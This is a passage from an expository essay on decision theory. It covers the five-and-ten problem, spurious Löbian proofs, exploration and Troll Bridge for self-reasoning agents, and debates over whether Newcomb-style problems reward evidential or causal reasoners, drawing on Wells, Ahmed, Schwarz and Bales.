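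As a piece of news, this is correct. If the agent found itself going right, it should conclude that it was damaged. But it would be better off if it decided to go right, and the only reason it never does is that it reasons like this. The tickle defence doesn't help much. If the agent checks its circuits and becomes certain that they are fine, it also becomes certain that it won't go right, and the ratio is undefined again.

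### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about one's own choice can also be self-confirming. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Obviously, it should take the $10. But suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. With basic conditional credences, it is free to believe that it would get nothing if it took the $10:

- Take the $5: 1 × $5 = $5
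- Take the $10: 1 × $0 = $0

So the agent takes the $5, as it expected. It has broken no rule of probability, and it will never find out that it was wrong about the $10. It could stay certain of taking the $5 only because of this mistake. If it had believed that taking the $10 would get it $10, it would have wanted to take the $10 and would no longer have been certain of taking the $5.

You might think that a sensible program would never start out with such a strange belief. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that arrives at it by valid reasoning. The program looks for proofs about what it will get from each bill. If it finds a proof that it will get more by taking the $5, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Here "if" has its meaning in elementary logic, where an "if" statement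 is true whenever its first part is false. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the program will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
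5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.
6. So the program can prove P, and it takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the program takes the $10 only if it fails to find a proof. A program that tries short proofs first and takes whichever bill they show to be the better choice will get the $10 in this simple case. But spurious proofs can be short too, and the program may find them first when the payoffs are harder to work out.

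Programs that learn from experience can have the same problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a logical inductor, which sets its probabilities for mathematical statements through a market of simulated traders. In the post's example, a rich trader bets that taking the $10 will turn out badly, and the bet is refunded if the program takes the $5. The bet makes the $10 look bad, so the program takes the $5, and the trader can make the same bet next time. A trader with false beliefs would normally go broke, but this one never loses money because its bet is refunded each time.

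People don't seem to have this trouble. If you know you will take the $10, you may have an absurd idea of what would make you take the $5, such as going blind. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, this does no harm, because you were right to reject the $5 anyway.

### Trying every option

The third remedy is to make the agent try every option occasionally. If the program picks a bill at random 2% of the time, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The rich trader then starts losing bets, and the program learns to take the $10, taking the $5 only about 1% of the time. This method is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter used for the small probability.

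Exploration works only if the program cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that if an agent becomes too sure it will take a particular action, it takes a different one.

One drawback is that some options are too dangerous to try even once. An agent can tolerate a 1% chance of wasting $5, but if it takes a 1% chance of disaster in each of thousands of decisions, a disaster is almost certain.

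Exploring can also give misleading results, because taking an option at random isn't the same as being the sort of agent that takes it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire a thief. If the applicant steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not predict it, so the experiment will make stealing look worthwhile, even though an applicant who stole habitually would never get the job.

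Newcomb's problem shows how much this matters for the evidential theory. Suppose the agent faces the problem many times, and the predictor knows its habits but can't predict when it will explore. At first, the agent usually takes one box, so the predictor always puts the million in it. Whenever the agent explores by taking both, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. It learns that two-boxing pays better and switches, and the predictor starts leaving the box empty. Now the agent gets nothing when it explores by taking one box, but still gets $1,000 when it takes both. So it keeps two-boxing and never gets the million again. *Two Major Obstacles* makes the same point with a version of the five-and-ten problem in which an agent gets a large reward if it can be predicted to take the $5.

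A random choice isn't evidence of the agent's character, so it isn't evidence of the forecast either. An evidential agent that gets its conditional credences from exploration will therefore choose as a causal theorist would. Causal theorists may welcome this, but evidentialists can't treat exploration as a neutral way to fill in a missing credence.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose testing hypotheses about what to do instead of testing options at random. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and over time its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and may go on rejecting it only if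 the rewards fall far enough short of those promised. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" is right every time it is tested, so the agent can't keep settling for $5.

This approach also handles a problem in which no agent can both know what it will choose and choose the best option. One option pays 1/2 for sure. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would take the sure 1/2, it would know the other option was worth 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, it would know that option was worth 0 and prefer the sure 1/2. An agent of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns to take the sure 1/2. But their results concern the long run, over an endless series of decisions, so they don't determine what an agent should believe about an untried option when it has to choose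 only once.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem, whose main results are due to Sam Eisenstat, is aimed at agents that protect themselves from spurious proofs. You want to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. The troll will blow up the bridge while you are on it only if you cross for a dumb reason, so the outcome of crossing depends on what counts as a dumb reason.

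In the first version in *Troll Bridge*, the agent takes whichever option it can prove to have the highest payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic that it reasons with are inconsistent, meaning that they can prove a contradiction. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing leads to something better.
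3. Then my axioms prove two different payoffs for what I actually do, so they are inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. This means that if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing really does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent therefore stays where it is. Staying isn't unreasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up looks wrong.

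The second version shows that this certainty can lead to a bad choice. Here the agent assigns probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that option. To keep the ratio formula from failing, it follows what the post calls a chicken rule: if its credence that it will cross, or that it will not cross, is 0, it immediately takes that option. As long as its reasoning is consistent, it can never be certain of its choice, because it would then do the opposite. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

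Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so the expected utility of crossing is below 0 if it is defined at all. Crossing therefore can't look better than not crossing, so if the agent crosses, it must be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once more, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross.

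The agent's credence in an explosion conditional on crossing is 1, even though its unconditional credence in an explosion may be only 0.001. This happens if its credence that it will cross is 0.001 and all of that is in cases where its reasoning has failed. Dividing its credence that it will cross and set off the troll by its credence that it will cross then gives 0.001/0.001 = 1. It would therefore refuse to cross even if an explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. If it instead thought crossing had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the troll, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−10) = 9.98.

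This case has the same structure as the cosmic-ray case and closely resembles the smoking lesion, with bad reasoning in place of the lesion. But Eells's defence relied on the agent knowing its own beliefs and desires, and this agent cannot learn by reflection that its logic is sound.

One commenter on the post doesn't find the agent's reasoning pathological, and summarises it as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do, so I had better not cross. The poster replies with a comparison to chess. To evaluate a surprising move, you have to work out what would follow if you played well after it. If you assume that only a terrible player would make the move, and that you would therefore play the rest of the game terribly, you may reject a winning move just because you don't usually make it. The comparison seems right for the second version,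 in which the agent has no independent reason to think that crossing is a mistake. It is less clearly right for the first, in which the agent can't prove that crossing is safe.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. A logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every ordinary crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. A simpler learning program that never reasons about its own code can keep crossing, provided it starts out optimistic enough. But chicken rules and exploration were meant to protect agents that do reason about themselves. Those agents need some rule of this kind to block the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, yet the rule can lead them to refuse to cross the troll's bridge.

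### Whether causal formulas escape

Causal decision theory doesn't condition the dependency hypotheses on the option, so it avoids the division by zero in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes might have a credence of 0.1 that the million is in the opaque box. She uses that credence for both options, so two-boxing is still $1,000 better. Imaging gives the same answer, and it also works when her credence in one-boxing is zero.

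Lewis's formula can also be undefined when the agent is certain that she won't choose A, because it includes the term V(A and K). In Newcomb's problem, the option A and the dependency hypothesis K together fix the payoff, so the term is defined. But when they leave the payoff open, V(A and K) is an average of the values of several outcomes, weighted by their probabilities conditional on A and K, and those probabilities are undefined if A has probability zero. The causal theorist then needs either Lewis's hypotheses about chances or Rényi and Popper's remedy. That remedy can't replace the causal formula, because, as Joyce stresses, it isn't suited to beliefs about what would happen.

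The causal approach also gives better answers in the cases that involve damage or bad logic. Going right doesn't cause a cosmic ray to hit the agent, and crossing a bridge doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent. If the agent evaluates crossing while keeping its credence of 0.999 that its reasoning is sound, it will value crossing at 9.98 and cross. In the five-and-ten problem, a causal agent could still be convinced that the $10 bill is worthless, but this would be an ordinary false belief about the bill, and the agent's certainty about its own choice wouldn't support it.

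However, we still have to define what it means for a program to do something its code rules out. The usual method, which Sjölander applied to the smoking lesion, changes the agent's choice without changing the causes of that choice. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that a program's action results from the activity of a great many transistors, so we can't change the action by itself. Some actions might take so much computation that the machine overheats, and a causal model that leaves out the transistors could miss this.

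For an agent that knows its own code, the supposition is logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover impossible suppositions. If we hold the code fixed and suppose a different output, we get a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the $10 bill is worth nothing. If we change the code as well, we have to decide what else changes with it, such as a predictor's forecast based on the same code. The causal theorist would leave the forecast alone, while someone who thinks the agent should one-box would change it.

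## Whether Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

Evidentialists also argue for one-boxing from its results, without relying on a view about how an agent should suppose an option. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Everyone knows this in advance, so it seems odd to call two-boxers the rational ones. Causalists reply that the predictor determined who could get the million before anyone chose. To assess that reply, we need to know when it is fair to judge a choice by the outcomes of people who make it.

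### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument takes its name from a taunt. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, one-boxers used to ask two-boxers why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Ahmed and Price gave a more formal version in 2012, which Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) quotes. They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see this, so causal decision theory tells people to take an option that foreseeably does worse.

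Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who has taken one box, and Chloe, who has taken two. Chloe points out that with some luck she would have left with $1,001,000. Erica answers that they should think about what would happen if they played many times. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, Erica's average would almost certainly be close to $900,000 and Chloe's close to $101,000, so Chloe's bad luck was predictable.

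Evidentialists can't just define a rational choice as one that maximises expected return, because, as Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, that definition assumes evidential decision theory. Wells thinks their argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose well and two-boxers choose badly.

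Gibbard and Harper wrote that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards people for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed, arguing that the two-boxers who left with a thousand dollars never had the choice of a million, because the million wasn't there. He preferred the word "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

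Evidentialists already accept that the richer of two people may have chosen badly. In Gallow's story, Erica and Fred have also played a version with transparent boxes. Erica saw that the big box was empty and took both. Fred saw a million dollars in his and took only that box. He left much richer than Erica, but she thinks he was wrong to leave the extra thousand behind. She says comparing them is unfair because they had different evidence, whereas she and Chloe had the same evidence. Chloe thinks comparing her with Erica is just as unfair, because Erica had more money in front of her.

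### When the predictor changes sides

If Gibbard and Harper's moral were neutral between evidential and causal decision theory, a predictor should be able to leave evidentialists poorer for choosing what their theory calls rational, as Newcomb's predictor does to causalists. Lewis tried to construct such a case and proved that the obvious attempt fails.

Suppose the predictor announces a new policy. He will put the million in the opaque box if he predicts that the agent will make whichever choice evidential decision theory counts as irrational. Otherwise he will leave the box empty, including when neither choice is irrational by that standard. The agent believes the announcement and is nearly certain that the prediction is correct.

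Let a be her credence in the million conditional on one-boxing, and b her credence in it conditional on two-boxing. As before, one-boxing is better on the evidential view if a is greater than b + 0.001. There are three cases:

1. a is less than b + 0.001. One-boxing is then irrational on the evidential view, so the predictor rewards predicted one-boxers. But that means a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so a is greater than b + 0.001 after all.
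2. a equals b + 0.001. Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Then a and b are both 0, and a is less than b + 0.001.
3. a is greater than b + 0.001. Two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards predicted two-boxers. Then a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, and a is less than b + 0.001.

A predictor can't reward evidential irrationality if the agent knows his policy, because such a case would contradict itself. Once the agent is convinced that a choice comes with a large enough reward, that choice is rational on the evidential view. The predictor could still reward evidential irrationality by keeping his policy secret. But two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know the policy and take both boxes anyway, so they can't claim that the outcome surprised them.

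Some philosophers objected that the new problem is possible and that the first case describes it. The agent is sure that she will do the rational thing, so she is almost certain that there is no million. The rational thing is therefore to take both boxes and get the thousand. Since she has zero credence in one-boxing, a is undefined, and the contradiction in the first case disappears.

Lewis answered that someone who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating. If she is still deliberating, there must be something about herself that she doesn't know. In this case, it is most likely which standard of rationality she will follow, so she can't be certain that she will follow the evidential one.

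This answer relies on the weak thesis that a deliberating agent never gives an option a credence of 0, but the proof may not need that thesis. If conditional credences are basic, *a* can have a value even when the agent is sure she will take both boxes. That value is close to 1 as long as she thinks the prediction would be right if she took one box, so the first case is contradictory again.

Lewis regretted the result, which he called a "standoff". Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree, because on their view nobody can knowingly face a problem in which the irrational choice earns the big reward. But the proof covers only problems that offer a big reward for a particular choice, so evidentialists might still do predictably worse in some other way.

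### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Wells looks for a problem of that kind, and starts by asking when wealth is a sign of good choices. In a game called Bluecomb, the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a highly reliable observer has put the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes and left it empty if you don't. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer than Green, but only because the observer rewards blue eyes. Blue would get $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while Green already gets as much as Green can.

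Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, and predicts one-boxing if and only if the scan finds a certain neural property, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells thinks the one-boxers' wealth then has the same explanation as in Bluecomb. People with the property usually get a full box to choose from, and people without it usually don't.

Evidentialists needn't accept the comparison. Blue knows the colour of her own eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, and evidential decision theory tells her to take both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. The agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't know whether she has the neural property. The observer in Bluecomb also ignores what anyone will choose, so the problem isn't fair by Eliezer Yudkowsky's criterion, which requires payoffs to depend only on the agent's choices. Bluecomb therefore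 illustrates the causalist's explanation well, but it doesn't show that the evidentialist's is wrong.

In another game, Coin Toss, wealth does seem to be a sign of rationality. A box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and your choice affects nothing else. Watson always takes it for free and gains an average of $1,000. Dudley always pays and loses an average of $2,000. Dudley gets the cheque as often as Watson does, so he can't blame his losses on bad luck.

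Wells concludes that we can judge choices by their results only if the people making them had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that the circumstances outside their control didn't differ systematically. Coin Toss meets this condition, but Bluecomb doesn't, and Wells thinks Newcomb's problem doesn't either.

### Paying not to look

Before his main case, Wells describes a simpler one called Viewcomb. It is Newcomb's problem, except that you may look inside the opaque box before you choose, and you must pay a fee not to look. The predictor has predicted only whether you will take one box or two.

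A causalist looks and then takes both boxes, whatever she sees. An evidentialist who looked would also take both, as she would after taking Pollock's genetic test. But looking is strong evidence that the box is empty, because it means she will take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the evidentialist expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. That is about twice what she would forgo to avoid the test, because taking the test was no evidence about the box.

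Paying for this may seem absurd, but evidentialists still end up richer than causalists. People who look in the box and then take only that box, even if it is empty, end up richer still, though everyone agrees that their choice is irrational. They do well because they nearly always find a million in the box, so Viewcomb, like Bluecomb, doesn't give everyone an equal opportunity.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

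The main case combines the two games. As in Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether the box contains the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice, and you can buy it for $3,000 or take it for free. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box, and then sets a light according to this table:

| | Forecast: you will buy | Forecast: you will take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | On |
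| Invoice in the box | Off | On or off, by a coin toss |

You can look at the light before you decide about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Buying the box gets you $3,000 if it holds the cheque and loses you $7,000 if it holds the invoice. Taking it for free gets you $6,000 or loses you $4,000.

Eva is an evidentialist who knows that she will follow evidential decision theory throughout. Suppose that she has looked, and the light is on. Wells assumes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. We can work out her credence in the cheque, conditional on buying, in three steps:

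1. If she buys, the probability that the predictor foresaw it and that the light is on is 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475. The probability that the predictor got it wrong and that the light is on is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075.
2. Given that the light is on, the probability that the predictor foresaw her buying is therefore 0.2475/0.255, or about 0.97.
3. If the predictor foresaw it, the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. If the predictor got it wrong, the probability of the cheque is 2/3. Her credence in the cheque is therefore 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2/3, or about 0.99.

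So buying is worth 0.99 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $7,000 = $2,900. The same method gives the other figures in Wells's appendix:

| | Credence in the cheque if she buys | Value of buying | Credence in the cheque if she takes it for free | Value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.99 | $2,900 | 0.67 | $2,700 |
| Light off | 0.33 | −$3,700 | 0.01 | −$3,900 |

Wells rounds his intermediate figures. Without that rounding, buying is worth about $2,902 and not buying about $2,678 when the light is on, and about −$3,678 and −$3,902 when it is off. Buying is better by about $224 in both cases, so Eva will buy the box either way.

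But before she looks, she hopes she won't see the light. The light is the only thing connecting her choice to what is in the box. Until she sees it, her credence that the box holds the cheque is 0.5, whichever option she supposes she'll choose. Buying is then worth −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth $1,000. If she pays the $2,000 fee, she won't see the light, and she will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She prefers that to looking and then losing $2,000 on average, so she pays the fee.

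Casey, a causalist, thinks taking the box for free is better by $3,000 whatever it contains. The light can't change her mind, so she has no reason to avoid it. She never pays for anything and averages $1,000 a game. The averages for Eva and Casey match those in Wells's appendix.

The predictor has to be much more accurate than in Newcomb's problem for this to work. If it is right less than about 96.8% of the time, the light doesn't give Eva enough reason to buy the box, so she can look at the light without worrying.

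Wells thinks Eva has no excuse for doing worse than Casey. A fair coin determined what was in the box before the predictor did anything, so Eva and Casey get the cheque equally often. Eva can also foresee that she would do better if she reasoned as Casey does. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is false.

### Whether Eva and Casey face the same problem

One defence of Eva is that she just can't commit herself in advance. If she could decide at the start to look at the light and then take the box for free, she would, because that is worth $1,000 to her. Frank Arntzenius and others have argued that bad results don't count against a theory if they only affect people who can't commit themselves. Wells replies that Casey can't commit herself either, so this limitation can't explain why Eva does worse. If every theory gave bad results without commitment, it might be unfair to blame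 one of them, but causal decision theory does well here.

Ahmed replies more directly in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists and end up poorer. He derives four possible decision problems from Wells's example. In each, evidentialists do at least as well as causalists, though they typically also have better opportunities to make money. He adds that in a different case, causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and do worse.

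We can get a similar result by splitting the game up at the points where someone has to choose. For simplicity, suppose that the predictor is perfect, and compare people who look at the light and always buy with people who look and always take the box for free:

| | How often the light is on | Average when it is on | Average when it is off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | 25% | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
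| Always take it for free | 75% | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Buyers do better than non-buyers whether the light is on or off. They do worse overall because they see it off much more often, and everyone does worse when it is off. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. So at the second stage, evidentialists do better than causalists who have the same information.

Whether the agent should pay the fee depends on what she expects to do next. According to both theories, someone who expects to buy the box if she looks should pay, and someone who expects to take it for free should not. Eva and Casey choose differently at this stage because they have different beliefs about what they will do later. Given her beliefs, each makes the choice that both theories recommend.

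Weatherson describes Ahmed's complaint as based on this difference in what the agents expect themselves to do, but doubts that Ahmed is entitled to it. In Newcomb's problem, a committed one-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably full, and a committed two-boxer thinks it is probably empty. If different beliefs about what one will do make a comparison unfair, the original argument against two-boxers is unfair too.

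I think this is right about people who have already made up their minds, but Ahmed could restrict the comparison to people who have the same credences and choose differently. That would rescue the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem, but it would also mean judging Eva one choice at a time, and none of her choices looks bad by that standard. Wells judges how she does over the whole game. His case therefore shows that evidential decision theory can be costly to follow over a whole game, which is a weaker conclusion than that it gives bad advice about a particular choice.

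### A game of signals

Weatherson has an example in which the agents' expectations about their own later choices play no part. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result. Chooser then calls "up" or "down". An opponent called Demon hears the call and guesses how the coin landed. Demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what Chooser would call after heads and after tails, and wants to guess correctly. Chooser's payoffs are:

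| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Chooser calls up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Chooser calls down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Chooser calls up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Chooser calls down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Chooser should obviously call up. After tails, the best call depends on what Demon predicted. If Demon expected Chooser to call up after tails as well, calling up gives Demon no information and calling down is a surprise, so Demon guesses at random either way. Calling up is then worth 34 on average, and calling down is worth 22. If Demon expected Chooser to call down after tails, calling up will make Demon guess heads, which gives Chooser 40. Calling down will make Demon guess tails, which gives Chooser 44.

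An evidentialist compares the two outcomes in which the prediction is right. Since 44 is more than 34, she calls down after tails. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Gallow's version of causal decision theory, which favoured staying in Death in Damascus, gives a different answer. Calling up is better than the alternative by 12 if the agent decides to call up, while calling down is better by only 4 if she decides to call down. So a follower of this theory calls up after tails too. Demon then learns nothing from the call and has to guess at random. The average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

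So the evidentialist does much worse overall, although after tails her beliefs about the game so far are the same as anyone else's. Even here, she does better after tails, where she chooses differently, getting 44 while the other player gets an average of 34. She loses out after heads, when both call up, because Demon can trust her signal.

Weatherson's target is the argument from riches itself. He isn't arguing for Gallow's theory, which has lower average returns than the evidential theory in Newcomb's problem, and some other causal theories agree with the evidentialist about what to call after tails. If we lower the payoff of 400 to anything below 60, the evidentialist does better, yet that number has no bearing on what to call after tails, the only point on which the theories disagree. He thinks these comparisons measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. That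 is a strange test for theories on which an agent should consider only what can still follow from her choice. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also holds that evidentialists' riches in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

### What to hold fixed

All these comparisons assume that the agents face the same choice, and it is hard to say what that means without taking sides. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causalists may order from a five-star menu, while evidentialists must choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would count this in favour of their theory. The description "choose something from the menu" fits both groups, but it leaves out the difference in their options.

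Schwarz distinguishes three views of what has to be the same. They favour different people:

| View | What must be the same for both agents | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's | Their information when they choose | One-boxers, in the standard problem |
| Schwarz's | Every relevant fact outside their control, including what is in the opaque box | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Functional decision theory's | Perhaps only the general set-up, even if they see different things in the boxes | One-boxers, even when both boxes are transparent |

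Schwarz thinks the second view is obviously correct, because practical rationality is about making the best of your circumstances. He admits he can't defend it without begging the question, but thinks his opponents can't defend theirs without doing so either. An evidentialist who evaluates a choice by what is foreseeable, given the agent's information and her choice, is just checking whether the agent has followed evidential decision theory.

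One of Schwarz's examples is a bet that Arntzenius described. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. You can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. If you know you will win, you would rather win $2 than $1, and if you know you will lose, you would rather lose $1 than $2. So an evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

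Ahmed answers that betting on the Red Sox does foreseeably better once you have heard the prediction. Wells also rejects the example, because causalists can't be relied on to bet on the Yankees. If a causalist hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Yankees will lose this time, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. Her theory is unstable here, as it is in Death in Damascus. Newcomb Coin Toss has no such instability, since taking the box for free is better whatever she believes.

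Adam Bales argues that the debate is deadlocked because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed. He proposes that a comparison between agents is fair only if their circumstances differ only in their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition, but they interpret "make a difference" in different ways. If it means causing something, the contents of the opaque box must be the same for both agents, and the usual comparison is unfair. If it means being evidence for something, the contents may vary with the choice. The argument from riches can therefore count against the causal view only if we have already rejected that view.

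Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the stalemate with a choice between three crates, which a perfect predictor has filled based on a forecast of the agent's choice. People who choose the first crate get a million dollars. People who choose the third get nothing, and causal reasoning seems to lead an agent to the third. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that they do $1,000 better than one-boxers would with the same boxes. People who choose the third crate can't make a similar claim, because all three of their crates are empty. Hare and Hedden conclude that this case isn't a stalemate. But when all three crates are empty, every choice is equally good. Bales points out that we still can't fault the third choice unless we give up the causal way of comparing people, so the stalemate remains.

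Wells's game partly avoids this problem. The coin toss is causally and evidentially independent of whether Eva buys the box, at least until she sees the light, so both sides should agree that Eva and Casey had the same chance of a cheque. The two sides can still disagree about whether to compare Eva and Casey over the whole game or only when they have the same information.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to break the deadlock by arguing that some two-boxers do have an opportunity to get the million. In his example, Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine. Button M normally does nothing, and button O pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain can detect a pattern that always occurs a few seconds before he chooses M, and sometimes before he chooses O. If the chip detects the pattern, a man called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an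 extra million. Jones knows all this. He presses O, the pattern does not occur, and he gets $1,000.

This is a Newcomb problem, because the pattern comes before Jones's choice and O pays $1,000 more whether or not the pattern has occurred. But nothing stops Jones from pressing M, and Black has made sure that he can't press it without getting a million. Ahmed infers that Jones had an opportunity to get a million. The claim that Jones can't press M without getting a million relies on examples that Harry Frankfurt introduced in debates about free will, in which a person can't do something because someone is ready to step in at the first sign that he will. Ahmed therefore concludes only that if the people in Frankfurt's examples really lack the opportunity to do otherwise, Jones can't complain that he lacked an opportunity to be rich.

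A causalist could reply that since the pattern didn't occur, Jones would have got nothing by pressing M. But on Ahmed's description, nobody can press M and get nothing, so this reply relies on a possibility that the set-up excludes, as the causal argument does in Ahmed's bet on the past. The case is less of a threat to two-boxing when the predictor is fallible, because some people who take one box then get nothing.

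In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe eventually proposes a different connection between money and rationality. She stops trying to give herself and Erica the same opportunities, and instead uses the comparison from Gallow's theory to work out how much money each choice adds or wastes. Over many plays, a one-boxer has an average of $901,000 available and takes $900,000, while a two-boxer has an average of $101,000 available and takes it all. Chloe compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. We wouldn't call that person a wise investor just because she is still rich.

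This standard has some uncomfortable results. In another of their games, one envelope contains $20. The other contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the player would take the $20, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. When someone takes the $20, the other envelope holds $90 on average, so she wastes $70. Someone who takes the other envelope gets $10 on average instead of $20, so she wastes only $10. Chloe therefore has to recommend the choice that leaves people with half as much money on average. Erica thinks this is silly. She also thinks she deserves credit for the million, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there. Chloe can't see how that evidence could earn her any credit.

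Examples can make either side look foolish. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, features a causalist professor who keeps putting a finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it shocks him either way, slightly more if he doesn't touch it. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant tune if he touches it and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better under either prediction, but he always gets a shock, and the people who walk past never do.

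An evidentialist wants to spare a visitor pain. Last week, a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that the evidentialist would not shock her today. The evidentialist therefore prepares to shoot the visitor with a stun gun, since doing so would be evidence that the visitor received no shocks last week. When the visitor tries to tell her whether the machine shocked her, the evidentialist covers her ears and sings, because knowing the answer would remove her reason to shoot.

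The visitor thinks both professors are irrational, but the professors point out that their situations have the same structure, and that hardly any decision theorist would call both of them irrational. Elga agrees with the professors. He suspects that details of the stories mislead us, for instance because we half believe that the outlets are ordinary ones. He thinks a full defence of either theory must also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

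## Fairness as dependence on choices alone

Wells thought a comparison between agents was fair if they had an equal opportunity to succeed. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it, not on how she arrives at her choice. They count Newcomb's problem as fair by this standard, and they have not been able to find an intuitively fair problem in which their own theory does worse than a rival.

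### A prize for choosing alphabetically

Suppose a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who always picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. Two people are offered an apple or a pear, and both take the apple. The one who took it because "apple" comes before "pear" gets the million, while the one who took it because she likes apples gets nothing. *Fair problem class*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses a $10 version of this prize as its example of an unfair problem.

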